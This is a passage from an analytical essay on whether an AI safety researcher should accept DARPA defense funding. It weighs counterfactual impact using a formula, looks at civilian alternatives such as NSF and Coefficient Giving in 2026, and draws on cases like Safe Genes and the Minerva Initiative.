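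To judge which row is closest to her own case, a researcher can ask the program manager whether anyone already uses the system and, if not, why not. If commanders avoid it because they don't trust it, she should expect good results to increase its use. Careful work can also reduce use. Suppose she publicly reports that the system still fails 5 percent of the time. If commanders respond by cutting its use from 1,000 times a year to 200, there will be 10 failures a year instead of 50. That is a bigger improvement than she would have made by fixing the system and leaving its use unchanged, and a team that hid its bad results would not have achieved it.

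## What the researcher would do instead: other funders and the use of time

A researcher who turns down defense money usually still wants to do research and needs another funder. If a civilian funder supports her, another safety researcher may miss out on that grant. So far, the calculation has used A, the value of what she would do instead, without subtracting the value of the work her civilian grant might displace.

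### Taking a place in a civilian fund

Let q be the chance that her civilian grant displaces someone else's project, and W the value of the work the field then loses. Her alternative is worth A − qW instead of A, and the counterfactual difference becomes

D = (G − A + qW) − p(N − B) − (1 − p)E.

Suppose she values the defense project at 8 and a civilian one at 10. Leaving aside what happens to the refused money, she should decline the defense grant. But if the civilian fund is full, so that q is 0.9, and the displaced project would have been worth 6, her alternative is worth 4.6 (10 − 0.9 × 6) and she should accept. If the fund has money to spare and q is 0.1, her alternative is worth 9.4 and she should decline.

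To estimate q, the researcher needs to know whether the funder turned away projects it wanted to support. The fund's success rate doesn't show this. A fund with a fixed budget and a fund that pays for everything above a certain standard might both reject nine proposals in ten, but one more good proposal keeps someone else out only at the fund with the fixed budget.

To estimate W, she should consider the project that just misses funding, not the average one. Since reviewers struggle to rank good proposals near the cut-off, that project may be about as valuable as many of the winners. W should also exclude any work the losing applicant would do without the grant.

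The person she displaces could also be the next team. A colleague who would have won the civilian grant might lose it to her and accept the DARPA money she refused, so that the two swap grants. His civilian work would then appear in the formula as both W and B, but she should count it only once because the field loses it only once. If his work is worth 6 on the civilian grant and 7 on the defense grant, the total is 14 if she accepts the DARPA money (her 8 plus his 6) and 17 if she declines it (her 10 plus his 7).

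The chance of rejection elsewhere is a further correction, and it matters more for most people. The researcher has an offer from DARPA but may have only an application elsewhere. If she has a one in five chance of winning the civilian grant, and would do work worth 1 without it, her alternative is worth only about 2.7 even if the fund is uncrowded. That is far less than the 8 DARPA is offering.

### The main alternatives in 2026

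The National Science Foundation was the obvious alternative for an American academic, but it made far fewer grants than usual in 2026. In fiscal year 2025, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, a funding rate of about 19 percent. In *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, Quinn (2026) reported that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. In *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, Ross (2026) had warned in June that the decline had few precedents in records going back to 1960. Ross writes for Grant Witness, a group that campaigns against the cuts, but the figures come from NSF's award records.

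NSF made fewer awards partly because of how it used its money. It held $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget in a central account that its ordinary grant programs couldn't use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*. Officials also told staff to pay for most new grants in full at the start instead of year by year, so the same budget covered fewer projects. An anonymous employee said most of the central money was for a program supporting fields such as advanced materials and AI, so an AI safety researcher may have had a better chance of NSF funding than the totals suggest.

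Her chances in 2027 depend on Congress. The American Institute of Physics reports that the administration requested $4 billion for NSF and planned 2,900 competitive awards. Congress had rejected a similar request a year earlier and provided $8.75 billion. In August 2026, NSF announced 12 new calls for proposals worth over $1.5 billion, and Quinn notes that it didn't have to return its unspent money that year. But while awards are this scarce, a researcher who wins one probably displaces another applicant, and q is close to 1.

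The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project was even more selective. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of the applications. An extra winner would have been competing with the 41 shortlisted projects that lost. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, so a researcher who refused a DARPA grant in the autumn couldn't have applied to it.

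Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran a call in 2026 for research on trustworthy AI. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another, for one- to three-year projects. It didn't publish the call's total budget. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a volunteer's digest of who pays for AI safety work, estimates that the foundation gave $10 million in 27 grants in 2025 and would give around $20 million in 2026. On that estimate, a $2 million grant would use up a tenth of the 2026 total, so q is probably high here too.

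The foundation limits indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 10 percent. AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million includes those costs. If a university charged DARPA 55 percent on top of direct costs, a full AI Forge award would leave about $970,000 for research. A $1 million Schmidt grant would leave about $910,000. The awards differ by $500,000, but the money left for research differs by only about $60,000. A university that loses money on overhead may still be reluctant to accept the Schmidt grant.

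Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which would make q low.

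There are reasons not to set q at zero, though. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, and it describes its staff's time as the main limit on its work. Her application could take hours that a grantmaker would otherwise spend on someone else's. The organization was also trying to recruit founders for new projects when it said people were scarce, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, most of its grants come from its own searches, and those searches may miss an academic whom its staff don't know.

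The bulletin's estimates for all the funders it lists total about $1.8 billion for 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of these numbers are guesses and some money is counted twice, but the increase is clear enough. In 2026, US civilian government funding was shrinking while philanthropic funding grew very fast. Whether a researcher who refused defense money would take a grant away from another safety researcher therefore depended largely on which kind of funder she could turn to.

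Some of these alternatives wouldn't satisfy a researcher who wants nothing to do with the military. NSF co-sponsors AI Forge, and OpenAI, which supplies the Pentagon, contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. She might see a difference between taking money from a military supplier and working on a military program, but she would need to decide whether it matters to her before counting such a grant as an alternative.

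### Whether the loser finds other money

If the person she displaces soon finds another funder, W is small. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used applications to the National Institutes of Health to test how much winning a grant matters. As *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes, they applied a regression discontinuity design to proposals from 1980 to 2000, comparing applicants whose scores fell just on either side of the funding cut-off. These applicants should otherwise be very similar. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because better scientists win more grants and would publish more anyway.

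Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 percent. They thought that many rejected applicants had found money elsewhere. If so, the loss from displacing an applicant would be much smaller than the value of the project he proposed.

A researcher can't use this result to shrink only W. If losing applicants do almost as much without a particular grant, she might also do almost as much without the defense grant or the civilian one, which would shrink the gap between G and A as well. The study also counted losing applicants' publications whether or not they still worked on the same problem. A safety researcher who lost her grant and moved to a commercial AI project might publish just as much, while the field lost everything that W is meant to measure.

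*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) found that estimates of how grants affect productivity varied considerably. The NIH result also comes from a period when medical researchers could choose among several large funders. Someone who lost an NSF grant in 2026 had fewer other funders within the government, though a safety researcher could at least try the growing philanthropic funds.

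Congress carried out a much larger experiment in 1969, when Senator Mike Mansfield secured a clause in the military authorization law forbidding the Pentagon to pay for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". He thought civilian agencies should support the rest. Congress loosened the wording in 1970, but defense officials remained more cautious about paying for basic science.

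Civilian agencies took over part of what the Pentagon dropped. The best-known case is a group of 12 university materials research laboratories, which DARPA (then ARPA) had supported since the early 1960s. NSF took responsibility for them in 1972, and they continued under a new name. Scientists with smaller individual projects had no such arrangement and generally had to compete with other applicants for NSF money. It is hard to say how much research disappeared because of the amendment itself, since the Vietnam War was squeezing science budgets at the same time.

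The laboratories survived because the government transferred responsibility for them along with their work. When one researcher refuses a DARPA grant, NSF gets no extra money to fund her work. She has to compete for its existing budget, and if she wins a grant, the project she displaces could be as valuable as hers. The Mansfield Amendment is therefore better evidence about what could happen if Congress moved AI safety research out of the defense budget than about the effect of a personal refusal.

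### When experts are scarcer than money

The number of experienced alignment researchers can't double in a year, as Coefficient Giving's budget did. Once the good projects have money, more funding does little unless it frees someone to do the work. The researcher's time is then the most valuable thing she brings to either funder, and she should compare what it would achieve with each.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined what happens when the government spends more on research but the supply of scientists barely changes. Most research spending goes on salaries, so if few new people can do the work, employers bid up the pay of those already doing it. Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of American households.

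He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel* notes that in his results electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, while civil, mining and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not. If pay had risen because the whole economy was growing, those other engineers should have gained too.

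Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high. A program that appears to buy 100 units of research may buy only 67 to 77, because the rest of the money goes to higher pay. He also argued that federal spending draws scientists away from private research, because companies without government contracts have to pay the higher salaries too.

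His data are decades old and cover whole professions, so the percentages may not hold for AI safety. The mechanism probably still applies, at least to the field's most experienced people. If DARPA offers someone enough to take the researcher's place, that person will probably leave other research to do it, and B should include that loss. Inelastic supply also makes a refusal more effective. In a program with a fixed budget, a supply elasticity of 0.3 means that each withdrawal removes about three-quarters of a project. But a single program can usually attract people more easily than the whole field can produce them, so for AI Forge the loss may fall mainly on the work its replacements leave.

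### The cost of changing direction

A defense program pays for research on its own questions, which may differ from the researcher's. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) points out that science agencies had long assumed researchers would adjust their work to suit such targeted funding calls, without knowing whether researchers did so or how much it cost to persuade them.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Myers (2020) measured this using the NIH's targeted calls for applications. He compared the wording of the calls with the abstracts of scientists' published work, since similar wording suggests that a scientist already works on the subject. The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call resembled their previous work. Myers compared the effect of this similarity with the effect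 of grant size to estimate how much money it took to get scientists to apply for something less familiar. His model also allowed for scientists considering how many others would apply.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an estimate from an early version of Myers's paper that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change in practice, required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits that figure but still describes switching costs as large. It also reports that targeted grants may more than pay for themselves, because the scientists who pursue them seem to be more productive.

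These estimates describe what makes scientists apply, which isn't quite the same as how much research they lose by switching. Scientists may avoid a new subject because they enjoy the old one or doubt they would win a grant. But a researcher could easily spend several months of a 12-month project learning a new area. She should subtract that time from G and add something for any knowledge she would keep using.

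She can avoid most of this loss if the program already funds the kind of work she does. An interpretability researcher might find that one of AI Forge's challenges is close to her next planned paper. But a civilian funder might well pay for the same paper, and then G and A are nearly equal and her decision depends on whom she would displace. Suppose her paper is worth 10 on either grant. On the civilian grant she would displace work worth 4 on average, so qW is 4. If the next team is certain to get the DARPA money and would gain 4 by switching to it, D is zero. Accepting would add to defense research, and declining would add equally valuable work to civilian research.

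### What the grant takes from her week

The opportunity cost of a grant includes only what the researcher has to give up to do the work. AI Forge requires 20 percent of her time, or about 50 working days over the year, which leaves most of her time for something else. Suppose a civilian project would be worth 20 if she worked on nothing else, and its value falls in proportion to the time she takes away from it. If she also accepts the AI Forge grant, and that work is worth 8, she would get 8 from it and 16 from the civilian project. The opportunity cost of the grant is therefore 4, rather than the civilian project's full value of 20.

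Whether she can combine them depends on the terms. Schmidt Sciences gives priority in its larger tier to projects that are a main focus for the lead researcher. A project that took four days a week would presumably qualify, but one she fitted around teaching and several other grants might not. Funders also don't want to pay twice for the same work, so she would need two separate projects.

The paperwork takes time too. According to GovSignals, an AI Forge team needs a signed letter of endorsement from its university, CVs, an estimate of the resources it will use, and a disclosure of any relevant intellectual property it already owns. The team must also prepare a pitch and a final demonstration, and the university usually pays for travel to the pitch. The university must meet basic federal standards for protecting contract information. University staff can handle some of this work. If the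 rest takes the researcher ten days on top of the 50 in the headline requirement, the grant takes up a fifth more of her time.

She should compare this with the paperwork for the civilian grant, since NSF and foundations also ask for budgets, biographies and reports. If she already has the DARPA offer, she can't recover the days she spent applying for it, whatever she decides. A new application elsewhere would still take time, and at the Alignment Project's success rate the average applicant would have needed about 13 attempts to win once.

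Most of the money in a research grant buys other people's time. AI Forge budgets can pay for postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, and for a professor's release from teaching. If the researcher already has a good team without enough work, the award may let the team do far more than she could alone in 50 days. If she would have to hire her team from other safety projects, she should also count what those projects lose.

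### Citizenship rules and students

AI Forge's citizenship rule may leave a foreign researcher with no leadership offer to refuse, and it also changes how a citizen's refusal affects other people. Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals from anywhere, and the Alignment Project drew applicants from dozens of countries. If an American researcher declines AI Forge and wins one of these civilian grants, she may displace a foreign researcher who couldn't have led the defense project. He has fewer alternatives than a displaced American would, which makes W larger. If she accepts the defense money instead, he has a better chance of winning the civilian grant.

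If the civilian fund is short of money and the researcher's work suits both funders, this is a better argument for taking defense money than the usual claim that a careless researcher would get it instead. The argument is much weaker if her alternative is Coefficient Giving, where her grant may not displace anyone else's.

According to GovSignals, a foreign colleague on an H-1B work visa can still serve as her team's technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must complete a justification and a separate form and provide two identity documents. The team can't take part in the pitch until these participants are approved. If her best collaborator doesn't want to go through this process, or the government rejects him, G should reflect the team she would have without him.

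Graduate students depend on these decisions but don't make them. Their own funding was also shrinking. Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* that NSF planned to award 1,500 fellowships in 2027, down from a record of nearly 2,600 in 2026. Each fellowship supports a student for three years and makes her less dependent on her supervisor's grants. The AAU, an association of research universities, says that uncertainty over federal money is already reducing the number of doctoral students some universities can support.

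A researcher who refuses a grant may therefore be refusing a student's salary. If another grant would cover the student, the refusal is only an inconvenience. If the student would have to leave research, A should include the several years of work lost, minus whatever the student would achieve elsewhere. But an AI Forge award lasts only a year, much less than a doctorate, so someone who accepts it to keep a student in the laboratory also needs a plan for the following year. Otherwise, she may face the same decision under more pressure.

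Students may also object to military funding. A student who needs the money and works for the only supervisor in her subject can't easily refuse. The researcher could ask her group before she applies and offer different projects to those who don't want to take part. If that means turning away her best student, the defense project will be worth less than she assumed.

### A researcher with no other offer

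Some researchers will find no other funder, and for them A may be close to zero. But universities sometimes provide temporary "bridge" funding when a grant falls through, a theorist can often continue without much money, and an academic who can't get a grant might take a job at a safety organization. A researcher should set A near zero only if losing the defense money would leave her with little useful research to do.

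A researcher can easily conclude too soon that she has no alternative, especially when she has an attractive offer. If she has applied to nobody else, she hasn't shown that it's true. In 2026, someone with an established record in alignment should at least have asked Coefficient Giving or another philanthropic funder first. The claim is more believable from a researcher who works in a less fashionable part of AI assurance, whose university won't accept low overhead payments, or whose family can't move for a job.

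If A is zero and she takes nobody's place elsewhere, the first bracket of the formula is just G. Suppose her work on the grant would be worth 5, and the next team would certainly take over and do work worth 4. If that team has another good project worth 3, getting the grant adds only 1 to the value of its work, and D is 4. She has a strong reason to accept, even though her replacement would be nearly as good, because she and the other team would then both do useful work. But if she expects the defense research to do harm, having nothing else to do is no reason to accept it. She would need to show that refusing would lead to something worse.

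When money is short everywhere, the next team's alternatives matter as much as the researcher's own. If the same cuts have left that team with no other work, B is also zero, and D falls from 4 to 1. She should find out whether her likely replacement has other funding before she treats her own lack of it as a reason to accept.

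## Whether taking part changes a program's design

Some researchers accept defense grants because they hope to change the program itself, for instance by persuading the agency to test systems more rigorously or to give up a use the researchers dislike. Such a change could affect every team in the program, so it might matter more than a researcher's own project. The calculation so far leaves this out because it assumes that the program stays the same whether a researcher takes a place in it or leaves the place to someone else.

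Suppose the change would be worth V. Let r be the chance that the agency makes it if she accepts, and s the chance if she declines. Her influence then adds (r − s)V to D. If a rule that all teams must publish their failed tests would be worth 20, and her presence raises its chances from 10 to 15 percent, her influence adds 1. People who hope to change a program from inside often forget s, but the next team might ask for the same rule, and she could campaign for it without taking the money. If she would be more persuasive as an outside critic, the term is negative.

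### When a program can still change

DARPA settles most of a program before it invites proposals. It published the call for Safe Genes, a program to make gene editing safer, on September 15, 2016. It held a meeting for interested teams on September 30, and abstracts were due on October 6. According to DARPA's *Safe Genes* (2016), the program would run for four years in two phases, pursue three technical aims, and not fund any uncontained release of engineered organisms. A researcher who first heard of the program from the call had three weeks to write an abstract and little chance to change these terms.

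| Stage | What is still open | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and requests for information | The problem and the rules for every team | Open licensing, outside testing, a ban on certain uses |
| Small exploratory projects | Whether a larger program follows, and on what subject | A public report of what failed, a meeting before the larger call |
| Award negotiation | Her own tasks, tests and publication terms | Freedom to publish, stricter tests, removal of tasks she won't do |
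| Reviews between phases | Whether and how her work continues | A narrower next phase, release of data, new tests |
| Arrival of a new program manager | Priorities and unwritten understandings | Written confirmation of what the last manager promised |

AI Forge gives researchers more early chances to influence its design than most programs do, because DARPA asked universities for information before the first call and the organizers will revise the research challenges every six months. Exploratory projects offer a different kind of influence. AE Studio hoped AICRAFT's pilots would lead to larger government programs, so a researcher there could influence later spending mainly by getting a striking result, whatever terms she had agreed to for the pilot.

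A researcher may be able to bargain over how her project will be measured when she negotiates her award. DARPA told Safe Genes applicants to define their own numerical measures of success, which it would settle with them during negotiations. It could then use those measures to decide whether to keep funding the project. A safety researcher in a similar program could propose a maximum failure rate or a requirement to report every failed test. But these stricter standards would apply only to her team unless the program manager adopted them for everyone, and they would make it easier for her project to fail.

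Publication rights also depend on the award. DARPA expected to restrict publication in Safe Genes and asked teams to give it four weeks to review anything they wanted to release. Applicants could argue that their work was fundamental research, which the government normally lets researchers publish freely, but DARPA made the final decision. It also acknowledged that a subcontractor might do fundamental research within a restricted project, and it exempted papers on that work from review. A university laboratory worried about censorship might therefore do better as a subcontractor than as the project's leader.

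University rules can strengthen her position. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department, requires that its academic departments be free to publish, but allows exceptions. AI Forge already requires fundamental research and expects open licenses, so she has less to ask for there, and those terms wouldn't be a result of her influence.

Safe Genes teams had to attend reviews twice a year, and DARPA kept later phases as options it could choose to fund. By the end of a phase, the agency has invested in a researcher's work and may be reluctant to lose her, though it can also drop her. Officials may also leave, and their successors may not know what they promised. Brad Ringeisen, who directed the office behind Safe Genes, left government in July 2020 after four years at DARPA. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*,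 he later became head of the Innovative Genomics Institute, which had worked with his office on the program. Such a departure might end an informal understanding but would not remove a term written into the award.

#### Telling influence from consultation

To find out whether officials listened, a researcher can write down the change she wants before meeting them and look for it afterwards in the call for proposals or the contract. She should also check whether the wording obliges anyone to do anything and whether the agency had already planned the change. A change that requires the agency to give up money, time or control is better evidence that officials listened than one that doesn't.

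DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) gives three examples of programs in which medical, legal and ethics experts advised program managers and research teams, including Safe Genes and URSA, which aimed to pick out hostile people in cities. Such experts may well catch problems early, but in the Safe Genes call DARPA promised only to discuss developments with them. An adviser who wanted to stop an experiment would have needed to persuade the program manager.

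### Air Force calls that let applicants choose the topic

An agency can also give applicants influence by letting them propose the subject. The US Air Force tried this in its Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which pays small firms for research and development. Its conventional calls could be extremely narrow. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* cites one to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added open calls, in which firms could suggest any technology they thought it might use.

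Officials hoped to reach companies that ignored the military. They believed that defense agencies had failed to attract software start-ups and that too much of the work went to a shrinking group of contractors, according to LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021).

The Air Force ran both kinds of call at the same time, so Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) could compare them in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Within each competition, they compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, the method Jacob and Lefgren had used for medical research grants. An earlier version of the paper used administrative data from 2003 to 2019.

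Winning an open award made firms more likely to obtain defense contracts outside the SBIR program, which the economists treated as a sign that the military was adopting the firms' technology. It also increased venture capital funding and patenting. Winning a conventional award had no effect on these outcomes but made firms more likely to win further defense SBIR contracts.

Open calls also attracted different firms, which were on average almost ten years younger, about half the size and less likely to have worked with the Defense Department, according to Breaking Defense (2021). The better results could therefore have come from the firms instead of the freedom to choose a topic. Comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost accounts for such differences within a competition, but not between open and conventional competitions. Howell and colleagues also found that winning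 a conventional call helped innovation where the topic was less specific. That suggests freedom itself matters, though different kinds of firms may still have applied to the broader and narrower topics.

It is unclear whether open calls would do as much for universities. A start-up with a product can sell it to the Air Force or use the award to impress investors, while an interpretability group mostly produces papers and free software. Such a group could do excellent work without attracting any venture capital or producing any patents. University laboratories already know how to apply for federal grants, so there may be fewer newcomers to attract. DARPA's broad agency announcements are also less restrictive than the Air Force's narrowest calls.

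None of the outcomes measured safety, either. An open call would let a researcher choose a project closer to her own interests, which raises G and makes it easier to change direction, but she still wouldn't decide what the military did with the result. Firms that won conventional awards got more contracts of the same kind, with no sign of wider adoption, which is a warning for anyone who accepts a narrow grant in the hope of gaining a say later.

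### Anthropologists and the Minerva Initiative

In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the Minerva Initiative, a Pentagon program to fund university social science research on subjects such as religious fundamentalism and the Chinese military. The American Anthropological Association was already opposing the Human Terrain System, but in May it reported that its president, Setha Low, had written to the White House budget office supporting Minerva's general mission. She argued that the NSF, the National Institutes of Health or the National Endowment for the Humanities should manage it because they had experienced peer reviewers (American Anthropological Association, 2008).

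The Pentagon's first call didn't mention the NSF, although officials said they would probably work closely with it. In early July the two agencies signed an agreement to collaborate on approving Minerva projects. The American Anthropological Association concluded in *Minerva & NSF* (2008) that the Pentagon had apparently been listening. The blog Duck of Minerva reported that the Pentagon would put $8 million through the NSF that year.

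This passes most of the tests for real influence. The association asked for a particular change, and the Pentagon made part of it within weeks and gave up some control. Officials may have intended to involve the NSF anyway, so the change can't be credited entirely to the letter. An essay from the Social Science Research Council says the Pentagon acted at least partly in response to it.

According to the same essay, the Pentagon kept a second track in which it invited and reviewed proposals itself. Even on the NSF track, it could choose some members of the review panels. Gustaaf Houtman, who edited the journal *Anthropology Today*, complained that peer review still wasn't independent, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers fear Pentagon will infiltrate anthropology*. The Pentagon also still funded the initiative and defined it around national security. The Network of Concerned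 Anthropologists objected to this dependence on the Pentagon, which changing the reviewers could not have fixed.

The association had advantages that a single AI safety researcher lacks. It spoke for a profession whose help the Pentagon wanted, it acted while the initiative was new, and it proposed an alternative that another agency could carry out. It didn't need to accept a grant first. A researcher who wants outside reviewers for a defense program could try to organize a similar request through a professional society, in which case s may be as high as r.

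### Gene-drive researchers and Safe Genes

A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a drive that escaped from a laboratory might alter a whole species. DARPA created the Safe Genes program to find ways to control, block and reverse gene editing. Its *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) announced $65 million over four years for seven teams.

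Kevin Esvelt of MIT led one of them. His team planned to develop "daisy drives", which lose a genetic component at each step until they stop spreading. In Scientific American's *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives*, he said he had accepted military money because he feared accidents by scientists more than attacks, and because nobody else was offering his field large amounts. Foundations had spent tens of millions of dollars on gene drives but had reserved the money for particular projects or institutions, so A in the formula was low.

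Esvelt also approved of DARPA's conditions, which required teams to work under strict containment, disclose planned experiments to the public and release no gene-drive organisms. He argued that anyone worried about scientific "cowboys" should employ them "to make sure they stay out of trouble". This is an argument about the funder's influence on researchers. Before it chose any team, DARPA had also decided that gene-drive proposals must include a way to counter the drive.

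Researchers seem to have influenced Safe Genes mostly before they took its money. In the call, DARPA referred applicants to laboratory safety guidance published in 2015 by Omar Akbari, who later led one of the seven teams, and other scientists. Esvelt had already co-written a paper on reversing a gene drive in yeast, work that DARPA didn't fund, according to Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing* (2016). In June 2016, three months before the call, his laboratory had suggested scattering a drive's components through the genome so that it would fade away. DARPA then asked for self-limiting systems. Its program manager, Renee Wegrzyn, could have reached the same idea from the scientific literature without consulting him, but he didn't need a DARPA award to propose it.

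Researchers who joined the program could influence its details. Teams could design experiments around questions from regulators and, in some cases, from communities considering the technology. They could also set their own performance targets, subject to DARPA's approval.

Critics doubted that good conditions were enough. Todd Kuiken, a policy researcher at North Carolina State University, welcomed the extra funding but worried that military involvement would make people abroad suspicious of gene drives. Esvelt shared that concern. The ETC Group, which campaigns against gene drives, accused supporters of playing down the military's interest. It also said DARPA was spending $100 million. DARPA told Gizmodo, for its article *Why DARPA Is Investing Big in Gene Drives*, that the group had misinterpreted a remark and that the correct figure was $65 million.

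In a letter in GeneWatch (2018), another critic, the biologist Christophe Boëte, quoted a released email whose writer said DARPA wanted "to vet our script to the press" before publication. That fits the restrictions in the call. But according to DARPA (2019), researchers spoke publicly about their work while they waited for journals to publish their first results. The program later produced papers on explaining gene drives to the public and consulting affected communities. It isn't clear whether the teams negotiated this freedom or DARPA had always meant to allow it.

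DARPA's ban on releases covered only Safe Genes. DARPA's *GUARDIAN* describes a newer program that seeks gene drives that could be ready for field use within 24 months, to eliminate the invasive brown tree snake from Guam. Many conservationists might welcome that, and a drive should be easier to contain on an island. There is no evidence that Safe Genes caused the new program. But methods for limiting a gene drive make it easier to justify releasing one, much as better assurance could persuade a commander to use an AI system. If a researcher accepts a grant because the program forbids some use, the agency may still pay for that use later, perhaps with the help of her results.

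### How funders and researchers shape each other's agendas

Esvelt's ideas could have reached DARPA through his publications, and this may be common. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied Defense Department calls for research from late 2007 to late 2023. They narrowed 46,175 federal funding calls to 7,187 defense documents. They used software to search these, group calls that recurred each year and identify common topics, then read selected calls closely.

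Researchers adapt their proposals to military goals to win money, while officials adapt their funding calls to whatever researchers find promising. The authors call this pattern "mutual enlistment". New techniques appeared in calls soon after they became prominent in academic work. One Minerva call changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time.

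This gives some support to the view that researchers can change defense programs, but little support for accepting a grant in order to do so. A technique can become prominent through research funded by a civilian agency or a company, and program managers read the same papers as everyone else. If a researcher could publish an equally influential paper on a civilian grant, r and s are about the same and her influence adds nothing to D.

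The calls also suggest that researchers have more effect on methods than on purposes. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports basic research, invited "blue sky" projects in 2024 but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016 its neuroscience topic included brain-computer devices to help people recover from traumatic brain injury, but in later calls the devices were for integrating soldiers with AI systems. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing mentioned artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" lets scientists avoid thinking about such uses, which makes it harder to defend AICRAFT as only category 6.1 work.

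The most troubling pattern for a safety researcher is what the paper calls the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise a technique, admit that it has a flaw and ask for research to remove the flaw. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility" in their calls for research, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. By 2020 and 2021, officials were describing much the same weaknesses while treating military use of the technology as inevitable. A researcher who warns a program manager that a system is unreliable may therefore see her warning used in the next call to justify spending more on making the system usable.

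The study has limits as evidence of influence. Widder and colleagues read agencies' funding calls, not their awards or the discussions that produced the calls. They chose documents to illustrate how officials describe problems and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. A call might include a new technique because researchers lobbied for it, a program manager read about it or a rival military was using it. Widder and colleagues are also openly critical of military research, though one acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

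A better test would be to collect the responses to several requests for information, note the changes each researcher asked for, and check how many appeared in the eventual calls. One could then begin to estimate r and s by comparing researchers who later took awards with those who didn't. AI Forge would be a good place to start, because its repeated calls let a researcher request a change in one round and look for it in the next.

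## What accepting or refusing tells other people

A researcher's choice can also affect people who have nothing to do with the program. A student may take up defense research because a supervisor does it, and a colleague may turn down an offer because a friend did. The signal is what these people infer when they see someone accept or refuse. To include it in the counterfactual difference, the researcher would add the value of whatever they do differently because she accepted instead of refusing. That value is negative if her acceptance mostly encourages work she thinks is harmful.

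What other people learn from a researcher's decision doesn't depend on where refused money goes. Even if the agency immediately gives the grant to another team, her students will still have seen her turn it down.

### When a refusal is informative

People learn most from a refusal if they can see it, if the researcher gave something up by refusing, and if they understand her reason. If she declines in an email to the program manager, nobody else learns anything. Acceptances are easier to notice, because universities announce large awards and many papers list their funders.

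How much a researcher gives up by refusing a grant affects what others can infer, because people refuse grants for many reasons. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she considers a program harmful. She would refuse its money 80 percent of the time if she does, and 20 percent of the time if she doesn't, perhaps because she is busy. Her refusal should therefore raise his estimate to 80 percent. But if she also has a good civilian offer, she might refuse 60 percent of the time even if she has no objection to the program. The same refusal should then raise his estimate only to 57 percent.

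An acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. A researcher with no other funder might take the money whatever she thinks of the military, so her colleagues learn little about her views.

A researcher who says only that a program was "not a good fit" could be objecting to war, the paperwork or the overhead rate. She can make her reason clear by publishing it, preferably with the change that would lead her to accept. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was unusually easy to interpret because the company named the limits it wanted to keep.

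### Who might be watching

A refusal probably influences students most, since many haven't chosen a career yet. Responsible Statecraft warns that military research money, recruitment drives and professors' partnerships with weapons firms could lead many talented engineers to spend their whole careers on military work. A supervisor who gets by without that money shows students an alternative. But they may also think she is careless about their prospects. An opinion piece in The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) argued that losing defense companies' sponsorship could bring the university more stop-work orders and another tuition increase. Losing every corporate sponsor would be far worse than losing one grant, but the two may seem equally bad to a student whose salary depends on that grant.

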